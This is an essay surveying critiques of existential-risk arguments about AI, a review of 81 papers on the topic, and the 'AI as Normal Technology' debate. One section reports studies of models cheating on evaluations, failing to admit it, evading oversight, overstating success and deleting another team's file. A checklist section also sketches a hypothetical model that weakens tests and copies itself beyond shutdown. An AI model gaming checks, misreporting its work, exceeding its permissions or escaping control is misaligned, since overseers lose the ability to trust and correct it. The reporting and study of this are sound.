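Their third criticism is of using expected value to set priorities. Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future of 10⁵⁴ people and concludes that lowering existential risk by just 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point would be worth as much as 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying the figures as Cremer and Kemp report them gives 10³², a trillion times more. Whether the error is Bostrom's or theirs, the conclusion stays the same, and a method whose conclusion survives an error that large deserves suspicion. Someone who puts the risk from AI at several per cent doesn't need this calculation, because the eight billion people already alive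 are reason enough to reduce the risk.

Researchers in the field had looked at a related problem years before. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is therefore a sum:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose that physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an accelerator will destroy the Earth. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the chance of destruction would then be one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds a hundred times as much risk as they calculated. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of doom at 95%, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the chance of doom would be 5% if it were, the overall chance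 is 68%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

The most original argument in *Democratising Risk* is that responses to a risk can themselves do harm. Fear of nuclear war helped to justify unprecedented secrecy and giving one person, the American president, the power to launch the weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They worry about how a government might use Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world". Bostrom imagined a technology so destructive and easy to use that only constant surveillance could prevent catastrophe, with every citizen wearing a "freedom tag" that contained cameras and microphones. His argument depended on such a technology existing, but somebody in power might treat the hypothetical as real, which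 is the danger Nordmann described.

The AI companies may be an example of a harmful response to fear of AGI. According to Gebru, alarm at Google's purchase of DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and people who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left to found Anthropic. If AGI is as dangerous as the founders feared, their response may have brought the danger closer. They could reply that somebody else would have built AGI anyway, with less care, but that is a form of the determinism that Cremer and Kemp reject.

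Cremer and Kemp propose putting such choices to citizens' assemblies and recruiting researchers with a wider range of backgrounds. Commenters on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's forum post about the paper's reception, raised some reasonable objections. One wrote that Cremer and Kemp often made claims without arguing for them, left out the reasons for developing protective technologies first, and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a vote.

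The post describes 28 drafts, more than 20 reviewers, and lost friends and mentors. Some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders, though Cremer did not know whether their fear was justified. Several funders replied that it was not. One, writing for Open Philanthropy, said that whoever issued the warning had not spoken for the organization, and others offered money for more criticism. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who depend on a few donors may keep quiet based on what they imagine the donors think, so even an open-minded donor would not hear their criticism.

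### What a community overlooks

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. But the make-up of a community affects which questions its members think to ask. In their account, researchers on existential risk have tended to look for a single hazard that could kill everyone. This favours AI, because one can tell a complete story of how it would do so, over climate change, which would do much of its damage by making wars, famines and other disasters worse. It also favours supervolcanoes over smaller eruptions close to vital infrastructure. Specialists in disaster relief, who regularly see one failure set off another, would probably have listed different hazards.

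A field's boundaries matter for the same reason. *What Is AI Safety?* examines a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. If the term covers only catastrophe, a minister who asks for a safety expert is unlikely to meet anyone who has interviewed the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. Gebru told Truthdig that one of those workers lost his family after five months of the work.

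The critics have blind spots too. Many trained in fields that study institutions, labour and discrimination, and they noticed wrongful arrests and underpaid moderators long before most AI safety researchers did. But several dismissed the idea that language models could reason, and people who had spent years discussing superintelligence on forums turned out to be better prepared for that question.

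## A review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people who worry about AI come to share their beliefs. In "AI going rogue?" (*AI and Ethics*, January 2026), Bareis and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI. They concluded that the scenarios were closer to what Brock calls "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

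### How they chose the papers

Blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about existential risk, but Bareis and colleagues wanted peer-reviewed arguments. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic literature, for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI.

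The search returned 233 results, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. Removing 45 duplicates left 188. The team read the abstracts and kept 110, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. The team also published the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) so others can repeat the review.

In an integrative narrative review like this one, reviewers look for themes and gaps and do not pool results. Bareis and colleagues seldom give counts. They use phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution", so a reader can't tell whether a considerable proportion of the papers means 20 or 60.

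### Minds, dates and missing power stations

The first research question was how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk. Many compare AI with people, often starting from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They then track AI's progress through contests such as chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Go. Bareis and colleagues object that this treats AI as humanity's rival from the start, and that winning a game or passing a benchmark is poor evidence of general ability.

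Other papers define dangerous AI by its self-awareness. Saavedra-Rivano divides the future into before and after "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness". Harvey expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues complain that such writers take machine consciousness for granted, some with an almost messianic confidence that it will arrive, although philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute whether it is possible.

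They are right about those papers, but the standard argument for existential risk does not need a conscious machine. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose work is also in the corpus, requires only that a system be better than humans in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues cite nine works as examples of defining AI by its mental states, but they also cite four of the nine, including three by Dung, as examples of defining it by its abilities. One of Dung's three is about how to prevent AI systems from suffering, not about human extinction.

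The second research question was how the papers handle time and probability. Several cite a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Turchin puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that building AI from language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues call such figures "technologies of distance", a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter. They argue that a number makes its author look like an impartial expert, and that anyone who claims a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage is implicitly demanding that measure.

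Readers can check Dung's date or dispute Turchin's 5%, which they can't do with a phrase as vague as "a serious possibility", although numbers can create false confidence. The corpus also includes David Thorstad's detailed attack on the forecasts. He argues that the singularity hypothesis, in which machines improve until they exceed humans as much as humans exceed mice, assumes growth that the evidence does not support. He points to slower progress in hardware and falling returns on research. If he is right, a sudden intelligence explosion is unlikely, though the standard argument doesn't need one.

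Some authors do expect a sudden change. Torres, who later co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, wrote in 2019 that AGI might be only a "momentary flash" before superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça go further than most and suggest preparing humanoid robots as "heirs" that would preserve the best of our species if we died out. At the other extreme, Hyde calls moral concern for people a million years from now "utter folly".

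Bareis and colleagues are most critical on their third question, which material and political conditions the papers discuss. AI needs chips, data centres, electricity and investors, but almost none of the papers mention any of these. The review found none that started from the international struggle over chips, a possible financial bubble, or the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Thorstad is an exception because he discusses the physical limits on making transistors smaller. Leggett is another, and argues that people have already built an uncontrollable superintelligence, "a corporate market machine" whose single goal is to earn a return on capital.

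The omission matters more for some steps of the argument than for others. Money and chips affect whether and when anyone can build a superhuman system. They have much less effect on whether training would give it the aims its developers intended, since that problem is the same whoever owns the data centre. Political conditions can also make the danger worse. A struggle over chips might slow AI down, or it might lead a government to skip safety tests for fear of losing.

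### The checklist, applied to a scenario

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a list of questions for analysts and policymakers. To see how the list works, suppose a company sets thousands of AI agents to work on its next model. In training, the agents learned to satisfy automatic checks whether or not the work was good. They weaken the tests that would have exposed this, and the next model picks up the same habit. That model copies itself to rented computers, and by the time the staff notice, nobody can switch it off.

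| Question, in brief | Answer for this scenario |
|---|---|
| Does it rely on games, benchmarks or comparisons with people? | Partly. It assumes agents that can do research, and high scores on set tasks would be weak evidence of that. |
| Does it rely on consciousness, or move from AI to AGI without explaining how? | It needs no consciousness. But weakening a test takes far less ability than running a secret copy, and the scenario skips the difference. |
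| Does it treat growth as inevitable, calculate the risk, or use dramatic language? | It gives no probability. "Nobody can switch it off" is dramatic, and has no mechanism behind it. |
| Does it consider owners, infrastructure and regulation? | Hardly. Somebody owns the rented computers, sends the bills and could cut the power. |
| Who is telling the story, and what do they gain? | A safety charity might raise money with it. The company might prefer that nobody told it. |

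The question about infrastructure is the most useful here because anyone defending the scenario has to explain how the model pays for its computers and why their owner doesn't notice. They may have good answers, which would make the scenario more convincing, or they may find that it is implausible.

The checklist is less useful for judging how likely a scenario is, since a story could pass every test and never happen. Bareis and colleagues wrote the questions for doomsday stories, but most of them work equally well on a reassuring forecast, such as a claim that AI progress will soon stall. The last question also applies to the reviewers. *AI Going Rogue?* (2025), the preprint of their article, lists funding from a German federal ministry for a project on whether uncontrollable AI is an existential risk. This is an ordinary public grant and no reason to distrust them.

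### What the search missed

Much technical work on AI safety never reaches the journals that Bareis and colleagues searched. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 383, mostly peer-reviewed, from an earlier systematic review. They found the other 1,397 by searching the work of 35 laboratories and organisations and of individual researchers, because the newest work often appears first as preprints and blog posts. They did not include the blog posts in the collection.

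So nearly four fifths of their collection came from outside the earlier review. Some of those papers may also be in Scopus, and the two teams were looking for different things, so the figures don't show exactly what Bareis and colleagues missed. But a researcher who tests whether a model deceives its users may never use the phrase "existential risk", so a search for it will favour philosophers and futurists over engineers.

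The choice of literature may also partly explain why the review found so little about politics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their safety papers with 1,770 papers on AI ethics and found concerns about transparency and inadequate governance in both fields. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a review of 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents, about as many papers as Bareis and colleagues read. That review covered large-scale threats to societies in general, and its 13 categories include loss of control as well as environmental harm, discrimination and failures of governance. Bareis and colleagues concede part of this, noting that critics seem to publish outside the two databases.

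The review also discusses two sources that were not peer-reviewed, a 2013 e-book and a 2017 blog post, as well as the indexed papers. Both sources are from Yudkowsky's institute. The review cites the e-book for the view that advanced AI depends more on a new idea than on hardware, and credits this view to both Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, though the book is a debate in which the two men disagree.

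The search date also limits the review. By the time the article came out, the newest paper in the corpus was at least 16 months old, and companies had since released several generations of models. Most of the evidence about the behavior of capable AI agents is more recent than the corpus.

The larger problem is that Bareis and colleagues judge the plausibility of the danger by the quality of the papers about it. If most papers on a danger are badly argued, readers should trust those papers less. But to show that the danger is implausible, a critic has to answer the best arguments for it, wherever they were published.

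### Thiel, Andreessen and Vance

In their introduction, Bareis and colleagues argue that fear of extinction already influences policy. Some of their examples are sound. Von der Leyen did quote the extinction statement, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio was appointed to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But they also write that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the "AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policymaking.

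*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, reconstructs Andreessen's argument that warnings about uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. He also considers the feared machine a contradiction, since it would be clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could make it go wrong.

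Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Thiel helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute in its early years but later turned against people who want to slow AI down. The three men have influence in Washington, but two of them have used it against the agenda that Bareis and colleagues say they advanced.

The article also makes smaller mistakes. It dates Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to August 2024, a month early, and credits the famous victory at Go to Aleph Alpha, a German company, instead of DeepMind's AlphaGo. None of these mistakes affects the reading of the 81 papers. The one about Andreessen matters most, because a legislator who believed it would misjudge who was lobbying for what.

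### Whether anyone can test a forecast of extinction

Bareis and colleagues, scholars who distrust the AI industry, make a complaint close to Andreessen's. They write that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven", and that people can only judge how plausible they are. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI start-up Mechanize to automate work, bring the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers little evidence for the claim in its title.

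A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Dung's forecast meets this standard because it will be false if people are still in charge in 2101. If the forecast is right, there may be nobody left to record the result, and either way the result will come too late to help a government decide what to permit now.

The optimist's prediction is as hard to test in advance as the pessimist's. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a dam will hold when the reservoir is full. Both expect it to hold at today's level, so another day without a failure doesn't favour either of them. But they don't have to wait for the reservoir to fill, because they can measure the cracks and take samples of the concrete.

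*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument about AI in the same way, testing whether each assumption is a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough to be useful. The claim that AI becomes more capable with more data and computing power is true enough of past systems, but whether it will hold all the way to superintelligence is an open question. The claim that nobody can list all the goals a system has learned has empirical and theoretical support, since researchers lack the tools to read those goals and cannot identify them all by watching behaviour. The evidence is more mixed for the claim that a misaligned system would hide its aims until it could win. Experiments show that current models have some awareness of their situation, but the rest of the case relies on logic.

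So the story as a whole is "neither proven or disproven", but it is misleading to say that of its parts. Bareis and colleagues themselves ask for speculation to be tied to empirical facts, and more of those facts are now available.

### What cheating models show

One of the most closely measured problems is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still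 using. Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its categories of catastrophic risk.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI counts any action that is forbidden or outside the scope of the task as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and says that the models often failed to admit it afterwards. AISI points out that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which supports what Bareis and colleagues say about benchmarks. AISI also avoids the anthropomorphism they object to, cautioning that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive, according to a Chinese report on the tests, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子,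 2026).

Misbehaviour also turns up in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users. An AI classifier rated about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions to compare them with.

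Together these results are good evidence that training can produce behaviour the developers did not want, and that a model may not report that behaviour honestly. Both points are part of the argument for existential risk.

Such behaviour is still a long way from causing extinction, though a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI systems are already going rogue and resisting shutdown, and that the prospect of a takeover is growing. An agent that deletes a file to finish a job shows a narrow aim and poor judgement, but this isn't evidence that it seeks power or could overcome people who tried to stop it. Nobody knows how to convert a cheating rate of 0.8% into a probability of catastrophe.

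The results are also weak evidence because both sides expected some cheating. To use invented figures, suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks today's cheating was 90% likely if AI is on course for catastrophe and 70% likely if it isn't. Seeing the cheating should raise their estimate only to 12.5%. It would be better to test something the two sides disagree about, such as whether more capable models become harder to correct even when developers try hard to correct them.

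By the same reasoning, if a high rate of cheating is evidence of danger, a low rate has to be evidence of safety, at least to some degree. People who fear catastrophe can reasonably reply that a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. But if they treat both high and low rates as signs of danger, the charge of unfalsifiability is fair.

Some new evidence supports Bareis and colleagues' emphasis on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. How often a model misbehaves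 therefore depends partly on what its operators let it see, and a test of one model alone could badly underestimate the problem in a company that runs hundreds of them together.

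## "AI as Normal Technology": why its authors expect slow change

Bareis and colleagues complained that papers on extinction leave out the institutions and infrastructure AI depends on. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on these factors. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the economy and society profoundly, but over decades. The technology may improve quickly, but people and organisations will take much longer to rearrange their work around it.

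### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They use the word to reject an idea they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is something like a separate species. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription that people should treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it. A reader can accept the description and doubt the prediction, since a system that is plainly a tool in 2025 might not be one in 2035.

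Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and say they do not know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

A "normal" technology can also have unpredictable effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published that September, point out that nobody could have predicted the effects of cars and social media from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect chatbots to become companions or feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by then. Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would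 not show that they were offering an alternative to talk of superintelligence.

A normal technology can also do a lot of damage. The journalist Derek Thompson lists harms that have been normal historically, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulators catch up.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The argument adapts an older theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages.

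| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last stretch of engineering; unreliable output |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each customer | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

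The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the central ideas change as fast. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the last ten years.

How long it takes to turn a method into a product depends on how much harm mistakes can do. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that took over two decades, because a company can't put unsafe cars on city streets just to collect data.

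Office software is less dangerous, and new products have arrived faster there. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a social media feed can need about a million lines of ordinary code around the part that learns. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, responds that AI now writes much of that kind of code, including about 90% of the coding tool Claude Code.

At the third stage, people have to find out what a product is good for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind those figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive during the hours they used AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own systems.

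Narayanan gave O'Reilly the further example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They could do many things that earlier models could not, but about a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users tried one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that GPT-5 then increased their use dramatically by choosing the model automatically. The main obstacle had been that users had to choose the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it with one update, which shows that some barriers to adoption are much easier to remove than others.

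Adaptation takes longest. A software company today writes one program for thousands of business clients, who adjust their work to fit it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that if AI could produce complex software on request, developers might instead write a separate program for each client or even each team. He expects that change to take decades, and says the delay has little to do with how fast AI improves. Air traffic controllers still work with mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

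Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can seriously harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

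### Why electric factories took decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical model is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work.

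*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who explained that electrification was slow because factories built for steam and water power still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electric lighting and motors did not reach the halfway point of their spread until the 1920s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (2003) describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades before productivity surged.

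Steam power was also slow to bring gains. The IMF (2025) cites research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain saw them only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to raise its overall growth much.

These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't all apply to AI. A company can adopt AI without abandoning a usable building, because the software runs on computers its staff already have, though it still has to retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AI can also help a manager redesign an office, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. The estimate of "decades" is also extrapolated from only a handful of comparable technologies.

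### Benchmarks and usefulness at work

If each stage has its own measure, a benchmark score shows little beyond progress in methods. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) discusses reports that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. As Narayanan says in the slides, lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. The exam mostly tests knowledge of law, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives less weight to practical skills that are hard to examine on a computer.

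Even slight unreliability matters in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, which would be an excellent exam result. If a job takes 100 steps and any error spoils it, the agent will finish only about 37% of jobs correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% correctly. A gap between test scores and useful work can therefore last for years and then close quickly, which is a reason to be less confident that change will be gradual.

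In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they did within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades. He adds that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified ability, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. The projection supports the forecast of slow change, but nobody has quite explained what is protecting radiologists' jobs or how long that protection will last.

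### The last 20%

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. AI does 80 of those hours' work ten times faster, in eight hours, and leaves the other 20 alone. The job now takes 28 hours, so the whole is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the job could never go more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then:

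overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI has sped up most of a job, speeding up the same tasks further saves little time. Halving the 20 untouched hours, perhaps by simplifying an approval process, would bring the job's total speedup to 5.6 times, more than infinitely fast AI could achieve by speeding up the other tasks alone.

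Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many jobs are closer to the first row. They report in their guide that AI often speeds up steps that were no longer bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made them quick. Regulation and other outside constraints keep the remaining steps slow. In competitive fields such as law, the gains from faster work may also cancel out. If both sides can draft twice as many documents, the courts have more to read and neither client is better off.

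Their opponents answer that AI able to do everything would do the last 20% too. If it sped up all 100 hours tenfold, the job would take ten hours and the limit would disappear. This is right if the 20 hours are work that AI can't do yet. It is less convincing if they are spent waiting for a court date, or for patients in a drug trial to show side effects. Then somebody has to change the rules or find another way to get the evidence, and better AI helps only as far as it helps with that.

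The arithmetic limits how fast one job can go but not how many can go on at once, so this kind of bottleneck delays a transformation without making it smaller. If AI proposed 1,000 promising drugs in a year and hospitals had room to test them all, each trial might still take several years, but then many medicines would arrive together.

### Alexander's reply

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Later in 2025, Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who worked on the scenario, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims in the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

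The first is that AI will spread slowly. Alexander thinks they focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs contracts, meetings and training, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. He thinks AI spreads easily because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal.

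Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the uses it counted included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because that is too short a time for people to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

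The two sides quote different surveys, and neither measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment. But the adopters that matter most in Alexander's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it doesn't depend on doctors and lawyers. AI companies employ experts in using AI, face little regulation and can use a new model before anybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay.

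This is probably the most important disagreement in the exchange. The spread of AI through the economy determines when it affects wages and output, so the evidence from factories is relevant to those effects. But a company that uses AI to build better AI needs very few other people to change their habits, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control could act without customers adopting it.

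Alexander next disputes the speed limits on AI's progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he does not think a law about learning in the real world explains why self-driving cars took two decades. Today's AI needs far more examples than a person does, and he sees no reason why that should always be true. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving, but his argument requires only that AI can learn from less data than it does now.

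Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would come to improve itself through a gradual increase in automated research, with no single moment of take-off. Alexander agrees that progress would be continuous, but argues that it could still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better technical design can't remove them. They say self-improvement is not a crux for them, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

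The third dispute is over whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no single scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Alexander answers with a joke paper "proving" that no machine can be larger than a human, since size has no single scale either. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no fact about whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

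Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that people are already close to the limit. Alexander finds it suspicious that the limit would be exactly where humans are now, since forecasters have improved markedly since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this improvement supports their view, because it came from better data and tools. AI is another tool, they argue, so human ability will rise along with it.

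This reply risks making the prediction impossible to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that if AI is compared with a person using AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. The original prediction avoids most of this problem because it allows the human team only simple tools.

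Alexander's last three objections are about safety. He doubts that people can control very capable AI without first making it share their aims. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to set some risks apart as "speculative". He also argues that people should prepare for a danger even if it is several decades away, as earlier generations should have prepared for antibiotic resistance.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer point by point because they feel the two sides are talking past each other. Their thesis is that AI's benefits and risks come from using it rather than inventing it, so people have many chances to influence them. They describe this as a weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". They add that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, since they are predicting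 AI's effects rather than its abilities, but it rules out most of the monthly news as evidence. They do make one dated prediction, telling the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025.

### Farrell's social technology

Some sympathetic readers think "normal" is the wrong word. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in *Prospect*, worries that it implies AI behaves in ways we understand from earlier technologies. The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further, arguing that neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor *AI 2027* captures how strange the change is.

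In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) proposed that a large model is a way for people to use information others have accumulated, and not primarily an intelligent agent. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell compares such models with markets and bureaucracies. A baker who knows the price of flour can decide how much to buy without knowing about the harvest, because the price sums up what many other people know. A government office reduces complicated lives to categories on a form. A language model similarly summarizes what people have written. These summaries are all useful, but they leave things out, often in ways that harm someone.

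Farrell borrows another idea from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that the Singularity has already happened and we call it the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, transformed human life in disorienting ways, and produced vast impersonal systems that nobody fully controls. Farrell thinks we are still in the middle of this "Slow Singularity", and that AI is its latest stage.

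Narayanan and Kapoor attribute delay mostly to learning, reorganisation and outdated institutions. Farrell adds political conflict over which changes should happen and who should benefit. A hospital may be slow to adopt AI because its managers haven't worked out how to use it, or because its nurses understand what it would do to their jobs and resist it. Better training would help with the first problem but not the second.

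Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) builds on work that rejects as a "category error" the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. By then companies were selling models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and comparing models with prices and forms doesn't explain how those agents behave. Someone who accepts Farrell's account can also still worry about losing control. Farrell himself describes markets and bureaucracies as machinery that cannot care whether it crushes the powerless, and a market can ruin a town even when nobody in the market wants to.

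### Watters's objection to "normal"

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect too little of AI, but Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, thinks they concede too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November, Watters (2026) asks what changed after their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). One possibility is that AI now works as advertised, which she denies. The other is that people have grown used to the industry's false claims.

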